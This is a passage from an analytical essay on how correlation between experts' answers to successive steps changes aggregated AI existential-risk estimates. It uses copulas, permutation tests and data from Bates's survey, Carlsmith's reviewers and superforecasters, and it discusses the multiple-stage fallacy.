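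For example, suppose the typical answer at each of six steps is odds of 2:1, or 66.7%. Half the experts are pessimists, who double the odds at every step, and the other half are optimists, who halve them. A factor specific to the step then doubles or halves the odds again, with equal probability. The pessimists answer 88.9% or 66.7%, averaging 77.8%, and the optimists answer 66.7% or 33.3%, averaging 50%.

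The specific effects at different steps are unrelated, so each group's mean whole-chain product is its average answer raised to the sixth power. This is 22.1% for the pessimists and 1.6% for the optimists, or 11.9% overall. Everyone's answers together average 63.9% at each step, so recombining them gives a mean product of 6.8%. The correlation between the log odds of any two steps here is 0.5.

Budnitz and colleagues recommend the same separation for earthquakes. Here, the shared source of variation is pessimism. The model is practical for a survey because it describes all fifteen pairwise correlations between the six steps with six values of b and six of s. It can also use incomplete responses, since a respondent's answers on the first five steps give some information about their pessimism even if they skipped the last.

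The model allows pessimists to answer low on some steps, because b can be negative. In step 3 of the 2022 survey, respondents estimated the probability that nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task. A respondent who worried about both accidents and misuse might answer low on that step and high on the others. A single factor may still be too simple if, for instance, one group of experts disagrees about the technology and another about how governments would respond. An analyst can add a second factor, but must then estimate more quantities from the same respondents.

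### A Gaussian copula

A copula lets an analyst choose the dependence between steps without changing the spread of answers to any one step. Ferson and colleagues divide risk models into the distribution of each input and the dependence between inputs, and say the dependence has received much less attention even though it may be just as important.

The Gaussian copula borrows its pattern of dependence from a set of correlated bell curves. With Φ for the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve and Φ_R for the joint distribution of several such curves with correlation matrix R, its formula for six steps is

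C(u₁, …, u₆) = Φ_R(Φ⁻¹(u₁), …, Φ⁻¹(u₆))

Each u is a position in one column, so u₁ = 0.25 marks the top of the lowest quarter of answers to step 1. The formula gives the share of experts at or below the chosen position in every column. The analyst applies it in four stages.

1. Replace each expert's answer with its position in the column, then convert that position into a bell-curve score. The middle answer scores 0, and one higher than 84% of the panel scores about 1.
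2. Calculate the correlations between the columns of scores, or choose them by judgement.
3. Draw six new scores with those correlations.
4. Convert each score back into a position, look up the answer at that position in the column, and multiply the six answers.

In an earlier example, a quarter of a panel answered 20% or less on alignment and a third answered 50% or less on containment. If the answers are independent, 8.3% of the experts fall in both groups. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 raises this share to 14.7%, and the largest possible share is 25%.

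The Gaussian copula can fail on a chain of three or more steps because it uses only correlations between pairs. The four invented experts in an earlier table had zero correlation between any two steps, so a Gaussian copula fitted to them would give 12.5%, the same as independence, but their products averaged 18.9%.

Two models can give the same probabilities for every pair of steps but different probabilities for the whole chain. In the example of Aida and Bjorn, suppose we draw one number from a bell curve for the whole chain and another for each step, and use Bjorn's answer wherever the step's number is higher than the chain's. This is a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 between scores. The chain's number is equally likely to have any rank among the seven, so the number of Bjorn's answers we use is equally likely to be anything from zero to six, with a probability of 1/7 each. The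 mean product is 15.0%.

The answers, as opposed to the scores, have a correlation of 1/3 between any two steps. A mixture with w = 1/3 matches that correlation exactly, but its mean product is 17.4%. The mixture draws Bjorn at all six steps more often, and those draws account for most of the mean.

A similar problem can arise with extreme answers. In a Gaussian copula, the more extreme an answer to one step is, the less it predicts an equally extreme answer to another. If a few panel members are nearly certain at every step, the copula may produce too few people like them and make the mean too low. Other copulas, such as one built from the heavier-tailed t distribution, pair extreme answers more often, but a panel of 42 has too few extreme answers to show which copula fits best.

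### Reordering the draws

Iman and Conover proposed a method in 1982 that achieves much the same result by sorting. The analyst draws several thousand answers to each step separately, as in ordinary recombining, then fills a second table of the same size with random bell-curve scores that have the desired correlations. The analyst rearranges each column of answers to match the order of the scores, so that the highest answer goes in the row with the highest score, the second-highest answer with the second-highest score, and so on. The analyst then multiplies the answers in each row.

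As an example, two steps have four draws each: 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% for the first, and 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% for the second. The averages are 50% and 40%, which multiply to 20%. If the scores pair 20% with 30%, 40% with 10%, 60% with 70%, and 80% with 50%, the products average 23%. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the draws and ignores the sizes of the gaps between them, is 0.6. Pairing the draws in order, from lowest with lowest to highest with highest, would raise the average product to 25%.

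Rearranging never creates or alters an answer, so the method works with any column, including one full of round numbers. It also works when a publication reports the answers to each step but not who gave them. The analyst then has to take the correlation from another panel or from judgement. Because the ordering comes from bell-curve scores, the method has most of the weaknesses of a Gaussian copula.

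### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these models can ask how far the answer could move under every possible dependence. Ferson and colleagues recommend this when data are lacking, and object to the "pernicious" idea that ignoring dependence is acceptable. The two-column version uses three functions, where u and v are positions in the columns:

- perfect dependence: min(u, v)
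- independence: u × v
- opposite dependence: max(u + v − 1, 0)

With u = 1/4 and v = 1/3, these give the 25%, 8.3% and 0% from the alignment and containment example.

Sorting every column gives the highest possible mean for a whole-chain product. When all the answers are available, the product of the columns' geometric means gives an easy lower limit, because an arithmetic mean can't be less than the geometric mean of the same numbers, and the geometric mean of the products stays the same however the analyst pairs the answers. In the three-expert table with Carlsmith's own figures, this limit is 3.40%, and the lowest mean that any pairing produces is 3.43%. For Aida and Bjorn, the mean can be anywhere from 0.097% to 47.1%.

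If only the column averages are available, the smallest of them is still an upper limit. Limits that Fréchet published in 1935 also give a lower limit, which is one plus the sum of the averages minus the number of steps, or zero if that is negative. For six steps that each average 90%, the range is 40% to 90%, and assuming independence gives 53.1%. For six steps that each average 54.5%, as Aida and Bjorn's do, the range is 0% to 54.5%.

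These ranges are often too wide to help with a decision, but some knowledge of the dependence can narrow them. If the analyst is confident that experts who answer high on some steps tend to answer high on the rest, the recombined mean becomes the lower bound. In the three-expert table, this raises the lower bound from 3.4% to 7.7% and leaves the upper bound at 16.0%.

Dependence can also have no effect on the result when experts give ranges instead of single numbers. If an expert says only that one step has a 20% to 50% chance and the next has a 10% to 40% chance, the product lies between 2% and 20%. A correlation would help only if the expert could also say which values within each range were more likely. Ferson and colleagues count this among the surprising results in their report.

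In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests representing missing knowledge another way, by asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Belief is the strength of the evidence for it, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them represents ignorance, though Lohn warns that they aren't always lower and upper limits on a probability.

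The brief concerns dependence between experts, not between steps, but it shows how much an unknown dependence can matter. Two hypothetical experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe and assign the rest to no catastrophe. If each has separate evidence, the standard Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, because the second expert's doubts add to the first's. Yager's rule instead treats their conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If both experts read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which for these two is the geometric mean of odds and gives 17.4%, about four times the Dempster's rule estimate for separate evidence.

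### Dependence in published AI risk models

The interactive model built on Carlsmith's steps uses Analytica, a program for drawing a model as a diagram and calculating with uncertain inputs. It treats the reviewers' answers to different steps as independent, so its mean is the recombined mean.

A later workshop on the model showed how a hidden scenario can link several answers. Participants noticed that "alignment is hard" could describe a world where some developers have already deployed safe systems for defence, one where small accidents have prompted strong countermeasures, or one where a dangerous system appears too suddenly for any response. Someone answering the later steps has to average over all of these worlds. If an expert pictures one world at step 4 and another at step 5, their answers lose the dependence between the steps before an analyst starts working with them.

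More recent models of AI risk use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events with arrows from causes to effects. Each event has a table of its probabilities given the events that point to it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out how SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, combines detailed scenarios with numerical estimates. SaferAI then built nine models of cyberattacks that use AI, which it describes in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

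The cyberattack models start from the risk without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) estimates this baseline from past attacks, threat intelligence and expert review, and stores it in a Bayesian network. It then uses a Delphi study, a survey in which experts revise their answers over several rounds, to estimate how much AI helps attackers. The experts' evidence includes AI systems' scores on two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

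*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Yuan and Murphy, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, uses Bayesian networks for a different purpose, to help decide how much cyber risk from AI is too much. Evaluations of AI systems inform the probabilities in the network, and phishing is the case study.

The comments below *Quantitative AI risk assessment* give two reasons why experts shouldn't just estimate the final risk. Unlike an overall estimate, an explicit network shows where the risk comes from, which helps people choose safeguards, and it makes disagreements between experts clear.

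A Bayesian network handles correlation between events well because its arrows represent that correlation, but they don't represent one expert's tendency to give high answers throughout. If an analyst fills one table with a pessimist's answers and the next with an optimist's, the result is a recombined estimate, however carefully the diagram links the events. The analyst could keep each expert's answers together by drawing one expert per run and using that person's answers in every table.

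The network can also include the source of the disagreement as a separate event. For the forecaster who was unsure whether the world was dangerous or safe, adding "the world is dangerous" to the diagram, with arrows to both steps, gives the correct 41% for the pair instead of 25%. This turns a latent factor into a question that experts can discuss. The method works only if the analyst can identify the underlying question, and experts may disagree about several such questions.

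### Whether a small panel can estimate a correlation

The main objection to all these models is that a small panel can't estimate correlations precisely. If 42 people answer two questions and their answers have a correlation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the data fit anything from a slight negative relationship to a strong positive one. Small samples are common in this field. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, for instance, warns that all its estimates are highly uncertain because of a small sample and fragmentary evidence.

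A six-step copula needs fifteen such correlations, and they can be inconsistent with one another. If steps 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, and so do steps 2 and 3, then steps 1 and 3 must have a correlation of at least 0.62. When respondents skip questions, the analyst may calculate each correlation from a different group of people and get a set that no single group could produce.

But the mean of a chain depends mostly on the total of the covariances, and a panel estimates their average much better than it estimates any one of them. If n people answer all k steps, the answers roughly follow bell curves, and every pair of steps has the same correlation ρ, the standard error of the average correlation is about

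(1 − ρ) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) × √(2 / (k(k − 1)n))

With 42 people, six steps and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of the average correlation is 0.064, less than half that for a single pair. The 95% interval for the average is then about 0.08 to 0.33. In the earlier lognormal example, where ln p had a standard deviation of 0.5, a correlation of 0.2 multiplied the mean by 2.1. If we take the standard deviation as known, the interval for that factor is about 1.3 to 3.4. The interval is wide, but it excludes 1, which is the factor under independence.

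Defenders of modelling also reply that zero is itself an estimate of the correlation, and an unusually confident one, because it allows no margin of error. Poor data justify a wide range around the best estimate, but a small panel gives no reason to make that estimate zero. Similarly, the nuclear rules require analysts who leave the correlation out to justify doing so.

Analysts can still use a small panel by combining its correlation with those from earlier panels. If earlier panels had average correlations of about 0.1, give or take 0.1, and a new panel of 42 shows 0.3 with a standard error of 0.07, weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared error gives 0.23. This requires earlier panels that answered similar questions, or at least a defensible guess about them, and a sceptic could fairly say that the guess gives the analyst room to choose the result. Analysts can make that choice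 visible by publishing the final estimate for several values of the correlation.

The exact value of w may not matter to a decision. For the 2022 survey, across all values of w, the mixture gives between 9.7% and 17.3% with the arithmetic mean, which is above the Future Fund's 3% threshold, and between 1.6% and 2.3% with the geometric mean of odds, which is below it. For that decision, the fund would need to choose a pooling rule before trying to estimate the correlation.

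## Whether experts' answers to different steps are correlated

If experts' answers to different steps were unrelated, it wouldn't matter who gave which answer. A commenter on Bates's essay proposed testing this by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the recombined estimates. If the answers were unrelated, the two sets should have the same distribution, apart from the effects of chance and missing answers. Bates replied with the averages.

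| 2022 survey | Recombined | Each person's answers together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.7% | 17.3% | 1.8 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

He concluded that recombining might be lowering his result by about half, though the figures give a reduction of 44% for the first row and 30% for the second. He thought this was neither obviously harmless nor obviously fatal, and his instinct was that an error of that size is tolerable when the uncertainty spans an order of magnitude. Another commenter thought the higher mean suggested that respondents' answers were correlated, and doubted that idealised experts would answer the steps independently.

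The two readings are compatible, because a correlation can be real without changing the order of magnitude. But Bates cared more about the share of estimates below 3% than about averages, and he didn't report that share for the 42 whole-chain products.

### How much missing answers could explain

Bates warned that the averages would differ slightly even without correlation, because some respondents skipped questions. The geometric means can show whether this matters. If nobody had skipped a question, the whole rise from 1.6% to 2.3% would have to come from −ln(1 − P), the only part of a product's log odds whose average depends on how the answers are paired.

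That rise multiplies the odds by 1.45, so the average of −ln(1 − P) would have to go up by 0.37. This average is at least 0.10 for the recombined estimates, because −ln(1 − P) is never smaller than P and P averages 9.65%. It would therefore have to be at least 0.47 for the real respondents. For someone who answers 99% six times, −ln(1 − P) is 2.84. With a mean product of 17.3%, an average of 0.47 would require about seven such people out of 42, and the other respondents' products would have to average only about 2%. That is hard to believe of a panel whose direct estimates of the whole risk average 23.2%, although a few answers above 99% would reduce the number of people needed.

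So something besides correlation probably raised the 2.3%. Bates's approximation for the 1.6% may explain a little of the difference, but missing answers are the more likely cause. He multiplied the answers in a spreadsheet, and the standard product function skips blank cells, in effect treating them as 100%. If he used that function, anyone who skipped a step got a product that was too high.

Missing answers are less likely to explain the whole gap between the arithmetic means. Raising the mean of 42 products by 7.6 points takes about 320 points in total, which is equivalent to eight people's products each being 40 points too high. An analyst with the raw answers could settle this by dropping the incomplete rows and recalculating both means.

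### The correlation matrix

Bates also calculated the correlation between every pair of steps and highlighted those so large that chance alone would produce them less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). He found more correlation than chance would explain, mostly involving the alignment step, and more positive correlations than negative ones. He accepted this as some evidence of a general factor of optimism. But he thought the correlations were too weak to change his conclusions much, and pointed out that his results had held when some of the steps were merged. The commenter who had invented Aida and Bjorn found the correlation matrix reassuring.

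Even if few of the correlations are significant, their combined effect on the mean can be large, because weak correlations add up over fifteen pairs of steps. If the standard deviation of the answers to each step is 40% of their average, the lognormal formula implies that an average correlation of about 0.26 would raise the mean from 9.7% to 17.3%. With 42 respondents, a coefficient has to reach about 0.30 to be significant, so if the true correlation were 0.26 for every pair, only about six of the fifteen coefficients would be significant. The average of all fifteen coefficients is a better guide to the effect on the mean than the number of significant ones.

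Under the same assumption, the alignment step is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Only five of the fifteen pairs of steps include it, so their correlations would have to average almost 0.8 to produce the gap alone. If answers to the other steps were that strongly correlated with answers to the alignment step, they would also be correlated with one another.

One commenter objected that Bates should have correlated the logarithms of the answers, because the method multiplies the answers together. Correlating the answers themselves, as Bates did, would be right for two steps, but for six, correlating the logarithms has the advantage of partly accounting for how three or more answers move together. Analysts could calculate both correlations.

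The person who invented Aida and Bjorn asked instead about the first principal component, the weighted combination of the six columns that captures the most variation. If every pair of columns has correlation ρ, its share of the variation is (1 + 5ρ)/6, which is 17% with no correlation and 38% when ρ is 0.26. Bates didn't report this share. It would need careful interpretation, because in a sample of 42 the first component would capture over a quarter of the variation by chance even if the columns were uncorrelated.

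He also checked whether people's timelines were related to their views on risk. Seven respondents expected AGI after 2070 and three expected it in 2070 exactly. He found no significant difference in views on risk between people with early and late timelines, but the late group was so small that only a very large difference would have been significant.

### People who gave several low answers

Bates gave more evidence in reply to a critic who suspected that a few optimists were dominating the results. He counted how many respondents gave answers below 10%. There were 19 such answers out of about 252, or 7.5%. If every answer had the same 7.5% chance of being low, regardless of who gave it, the counts would follow the binomial distribution in the last column.

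| Answers below 10% | Respondents | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 26.2 |
| One | 5 | 12.8 |
| Two | 2 | 2.6 |
| Three | 2 | 0.3 |
| Four or more | 1 | 0.02 |

Three people gave at least three low answers. If answers to different steps were independent, the expected number of such people would be 0.3, and the chance of three or more would be about 0.4%. This calculation assumes that nobody skipped a question and that low answers are equally common at every step. If low answers were instead concentrated on a few steps, the expected number would be even lower, so an error in the second assumption would mean the calculation understates the evidence against independence.

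Bates saw some optimism bias in these counts, but not enough to change his conclusion. The clustering of low answers still affects the mean. In the real panel, 76% of people gave no low answer, while only about 62% of recombined estimates would contain none. If we treat any product with a low answer as roughly zero, and the remaining answers as independent, keeping each person's answers together raises the mean by about 22%. On a log scale, that is around a third of the gap between 9.7% and 17.3%. The rest must come from correlation among the less extreme answers, or from missing answers.

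### Shuffling the columns

A permutation test would measure all of this at once, using nothing but the raw answers.

1. Keep the respondents who answered all six steps, and average their whole-chain products.
2. Shuffle each column separately, so that every step keeps its answers but they belong to random people.
3. Multiply across the new rows and average the products.
4. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled average is at least as high as the real one.

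If 20 of 10,000 shuffles reach the real average, an average that high would occur about 0.2% of the time if the answers were independent. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, and the first stage removes the problem of missing answers. An analyst can replace the average with another quantity, such as the share of products below 3% or the number of people with three low answers.

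We can estimate roughly what the test would find. With two columns, the shuffled averages have a standard deviation of s₁s₂/√(n − 1), where s₁ and s₂ are the columns' standard deviations and n is the number of people. A similar calculation works for six columns. If the answers to each step have a standard deviation of 40% of their average, the shuffled averages for 42 people would have a standard deviation of about one percentage point around 9.7%. With the widest spread that Bates's reported results allow, it would be about three points. Even then, a real average of 17.3% would be more than two standard deviations above 9.7%, provided that missing answers haven't inflated it.

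### Carlsmith's reviewers

The reviewers of Carlsmith's report are a second panel, and their individual answers are public. Twelve people wrote reviews, and nine gave a single number for every step.

| Reviewer | Feasible | Incentives | Hard to align | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
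| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
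| Average | 61.9% | 67.2% | 52.2% | 57.6% | 53.3% | 83.8% | 11.2% |

Multiplying the column averages gives 5.6%, half the mean obtained by keeping each reviewer's answers together. If the columns were shuffled, the mean would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the actual mean is roughly four standard deviations above the value expected under independence. Sorting every column would raise the mean to its maximum of 17.3%, which is coincidentally the same as the survey figure. The actual mean is about halfway between the value under independence and that maximum.

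The fifteen correlations average 0.30. Three are negative, and only one, the correlation of 0.91 between the difficulty of alignment and disempowerment, would be significant at the 5% level in a panel of nine. The mean can therefore double even when only one correlation is significant. Alignment is among the steps most correlated with the others, as it was in Bates's survey.

No single reviewer accounts for this result. Without Kokotajlo, the most worried of the nine, the means are 7.1% and 4.0%, still a ratio of 1.8. Without Thorstad, who gave the two lowest answers, the ratio is 1.6. But without both Kokotajlo and Lifland, it falls to 1.4, so much of the effect depends on two people who are worried at every step.

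These nine rows have no missing answers, so they can be compared with the survey's geometric means. Keeping each reviewer's answers together doubles the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean of odds by at most 8%. In the survey, the same change raised the geometric mean of odds by 45%. This difference is another reason to suspect that missing answers affected the survey's figures.

Leaving out incomplete reviews has its own drawback, because it discards the totals those reviewers gave. Soares objected to estimating so many stages and answered several of them together, but put the total above 77%. Another reviewer left the last step blank and gave a total of 2%, and a third used bounds instead of numbers and gave a total below 0.001%. If we treat 77% and 0.001% as exact totals, the twelve reviewers' own totals average about 16.8%. Kokotajlo's stated total was 65%, but his answers to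 the individual steps multiply to 43.5%.

Several of the reviewers' comments mention warning shots, meaning early accidents that alert people to the danger without being disastrous. Expecting them could be a common cause of experts' answers to different steps. Kokotajlo thought much of the optimism about AI depends on, or correlates with, expecting warning shots, and Nanda wanted a separate step for them. Someone who expects warning shots and a good response to them has a reason to give low probabilities for several steps.

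The same belief can also lower one answer and raise another. The anonymous reviewer in the table was optimistic that warning shots would prevent serious damage, and gave such damage a probability of only 10%. But the next probability is conditional on that damage, which would mean the safeguards had already failed, and this reviewer put disempowerment at 90%. An expert who is optimistic overall can therefore give high probabilities to later steps, which weakens the correlation between steps.

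### Superforecasters

The forecasting company Good Judgment put the same six questions to 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Ten were experts on AI. They answered in September 2022, working alone, and 20 of them gave numbers for every step. Multiplying their average answers to the six steps gives 0.89%, while multiplying each person's own answers and then averaging the results gives 1.48%.

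That looks like the pattern in the other two panels, but it depends on one forecaster, who answered 85%, 95%, 100%, 100%, 20% and 99%. Without this forecaster, the two means are 0.70% and 0.71%. Shuffling the full table, including this forecaster, would give a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points, so the gap is only 1.3 standard deviations and could easily be chance. The correlation between difficulty of alignment and disempowerment is 0.17 here, compared with 0.91 among the reviewers.

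| Panel | Recombined mean | Whole-chain mean | Ratio | Ratio without the highest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 survey | 9.7% | 17.3% | 1.8 | not reported |
| Nine reviewers | 5.6% | 11.2% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 20 superforecasters | 0.89% | 1.48% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Reviewers and superforecasters together | 1.9% | 4.5% | 2.4 | not calculated |

The last row shows that correlation depends partly on who is on the panel. Superforecasters gave much lower answers than the reviewers on the final three steps. When an analyst combines the two groups, someone's answer to one of these steps helps indicate which group they belong to, and so helps predict their answers to the others. The ratio for the combined panel is higher than for either group alone. If a survey recruits from several communities, as Bates's did, its answers can be correlated for this reason even if there is little correlation within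 each community.

Some of the superforecasters also seem to have answered the later steps with running totals (the probability that everything up to that point happens) instead of conditional probabilities. One gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three steps and a total of 5%, but multiplying all six answers gives 0.007%. Another gave 40%, 15% and 10% for the same steps and a total of 15%, but the product is 0.4%. Running totals themselves create correlation between the answers, because a low estimate at one step carries into every later one. Comparing each person's product with their stated total is an easy way to catch this before calculating any correlations.

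### Signs of a general outlook on AI

Public estimates of the total risk make it hard to accept that experts' answers to different steps are completely independent. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. A total of 99% requires at least 99% at every step. If one expert in ten gave an answer that high at each of six steps, and the answers were independent, only one expert in a million would do so at all six. Some experts may settle on a total without thinking in steps, but any answers they then gave to the steps would have to fit that total, so those answers would also be correlated.

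A survey by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and behaviour, provides some broader evidence. It asked people how concerned they were about 16 AI issues, including job losses and plagiarism. A factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many answers, found that one factor accounted for about half of the variation, compared with about 6% if the concerns were uncorrelated. If all pairs of concerns were equally correlated, the correlation between any two would be about 0.47.

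This is a strong general tendency, but the respondents weren't an expert panel, and they rated concern rather than probability. People also differ in how readily they use the high end of a rating scale, which would make all 16 answers correlated even if the underlying beliefs weren't. Estimating conditional probabilities for the steps of an argument requires finer distinctions, so the correlation between those estimates could well be lower.

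The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked superforecasters and subject experts about a range of threats to humanity. The two groups still disagreed significantly about several kinds of extinction after arguing about them. One participant recalled that it was tedious to reword the same overall scepticism to fit many slightly different questions. This describes how one forecaster's answers to different questions were correlated, though it is only one person's account. The participant also felt that asking so many questions about extinction encouraged people to take the risk seriously, which would raise everyone's answers.

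The order of questions can have a similar effect. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a study in which experts gave a probability for each of a series of tasks, arranged by how long people had taken to solve them. Some participants felt inclined to raise their probability with each new task. If some people do this more than others, they will give higher answers to all the later questions, and those answers will be correlated. An increase that is the same for everyone would change the average answer to each question but not the correlations. The study can't show how large this effect is, because only seven experts answered for every task and the researchers had to remove data from two who had misunderstood the question.

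### Expert judgement outside AI

Researchers in other fields have collected far more data on experts' errors. One of the main collections, at Delft University of Technology, holds 45 studies and over 7,000 probability distributions from experts in fields such as nuclear power, banking and volcanoes, according to *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023). The researchers often knew or later learned the true answers to the questions they asked, so analysts can measure the experts' errors.

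A much-cited result from such studies concerns correlation between experts, not between their answers to different steps. In 2017, Wilson found correlations between experts of 0.67 or higher in 93% of the studies he tested, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020). That paper also reports the same kind of correlation for three experts of its own. One pair had a correlation typical of those Wilson found, another had a strong negative correlation, and the third pair had none.

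Between-expert correlation of this kind doesn't measure a general tendency to answer high, because the calculation first subtracts each expert's own average. Suppose one expert's errors on three questions are −5, 10 and 20 points, and another's are 15, 30 and 40. The correlation is exactly 1, even though the second expert is 20 points higher every time. To measure between-question correlation, an analyst would instead subtract each question's average, then check whether the experts who are above average on one question are above average on the rest.

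*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) addresses this question more closely. Cooke's Classical Model tests experts on questions with known answers, called seed variables, and gives more weight to experts who do well. If an expert's errors on different seeds are correlated, the test provides less information than the same number of independent questions would. By the standard formula for averaging equally correlated measurements, ten questions with a correlation of 0.2 provide as much information as about 3.6 independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.2)).

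The analysis covers 45 studies with 453 experts, who each answered between 7 and 21 seed questions (median 10). Across all the studies, it tests how sensitive the experts' scores are to dependence. It estimates the dependence itself in three social science case studies, where the seed questions are labelled by region, period and quantity, which makes it possible to tell which ones are closely related. The steps towards an AI catastrophe have no such labels, and experts disagree about which steps depend on the same facts.

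## Whether the correlation is an error to remove or information to keep

When a panel's answers are correlated, an analyst has to decide what the correlation means. A commenter on Bates's 2022 essay wrote that we might want to erase the correlation by scrambling different people's answers together, "because it mainly reflects reasoning errors", or preserve it by leaving each person's answers intact, "because it reflects the structure of the situation".

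The choice between removing and keeping the correlation determines whether Bjorn's forecast should gain weight relative to Aida's once the first step has happened. It should if his first answer came from a sound view of something that affects both steps, but not if he is just gloomy.

### Errors that link the answers

A habit of choosing numbers in a certain range can link a person's answers, just as mood did in the earlier panel that was half gloomy and half cheerful. One critic noticed that a forecaster had given nearly the same probability to two of Carlsmith's steps, that alignment would be hard and that AI would disempower humanity. The first depends on engineers' skill at controlling what an AI aims for, and the second on how well society could resist it. The critic thought the right figure for such speculative events might be anywhere from one in a billion to almost one, and so found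 it odd that both answers fell between 75% and 85%. The forecaster replied that two of any six answers are likely to be close, and that a person's best estimate in limited time may be middling even if the ideal one would be extreme. That seems a fair defence of one person's answers. But if some members of a panel habitually answer in the 70s and 80s and others in the 20s and 30s, the panel's answers to different steps will be correlated whatever its members know about AI.

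Respondents may also read two steps as partly the same question. Suppose two people treat "the AI does great damage" and "the AI disempowers humanity" as a single event, which one considers 60% likely and the other 10%. Each should give their own figure for the first step and 100% for the second. If they repeat their figure for the second step, they count the same doubt twice. Their products are then 36% and 1%, which average 18.5%, although their real views average 35%. Recombining answers across respondents removes the correlation this mistake created, but makes the estimate worse by lowering it further, to about 12%.

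### A cause behind several steps

The same critic gave an example of a shared cause. If serious obstacles keep AI merely very good at its tasks instead of overpowering, people are less likely to build dangerous systems, want to deploy them, suffer great damage from them or lose control to them. An expert who expects no such obstacles has a single reason for four high answers. Similarly, someone who thinks strong incentives usually defeat caution should expect companies both to want to build dangerous systems and to deploy them carelessly.

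In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) similarly argues that when a model pictures safety as a series of layers, someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another should put the risk higher than it first appears, because of structural relations between the layers. In an earlier two-step example, uncertainty about whether the world is dangerous or safe likewise raised the probability that both steps happen from 25% to 41%.

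But a shared cause doesn't mean that a panel's estimate is too low. If everyone overestimates how capable AI will become, every answer may be too high, whichever way an analyst pairs them.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against estimating an event's probability by listing the stages it must pass through, giving each a probability and multiplying. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying six probabilities of 50% gives about 1.6%.

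By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low forecast in August may have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was assuming that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only a 50% chance of passing each of the last two.

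Correcting that mistake alone roughly triples the forecast, from 1.6% to 4.7%, but it is still low. The example is also weaker evidence than it looks. Traders in March knew how many delegates Trump had and which rivals remained, whereas Silver could assume only that Trump had got through four stages. Yudkowsky also chose the example after the forecast had failed, and a forecaster who gives many candidates a 2% chance should expect one in fifty to win.

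The charge covers several errors. People underestimate how much they would have to revise their picture of the world if it had already surprised them several times. They are also reluctant to give extreme probabilities. If six steps each have a 98% chance, the product is 89%, but a forecaster who never goes above 80% gets at most 26%. They may also treat a step as essential when the event could happen without it. A motivated sceptic can list more steps to make the product smaller.

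One writer who accepts the charge adds that forecasters often multiply probabilities because someone else disagrees with them. If the first three steps happen against a forecaster's expectations, that is evidence for the other person's view, but the forecaster may not understand that view well enough to use it. The writer compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on three unrelated companies. The trader should be warier of a fourth bet, even if the reasons for it are unrelated to the first three.

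### Replies to the charge

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities can't be a fallacy. Critics complain that the name "multiple stage fallacy" invites people to dismiss any estimate with several stages without identifying a wrong number in it. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that he wasn't a motivated sceptic. He said he wanted cryonics to work, chose the probability at which he would sign up before he built the model, and would have signed up if his estimate had reached it. He conceded that his first version needed work, but defended the approach because it makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more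 smoothly than they do.

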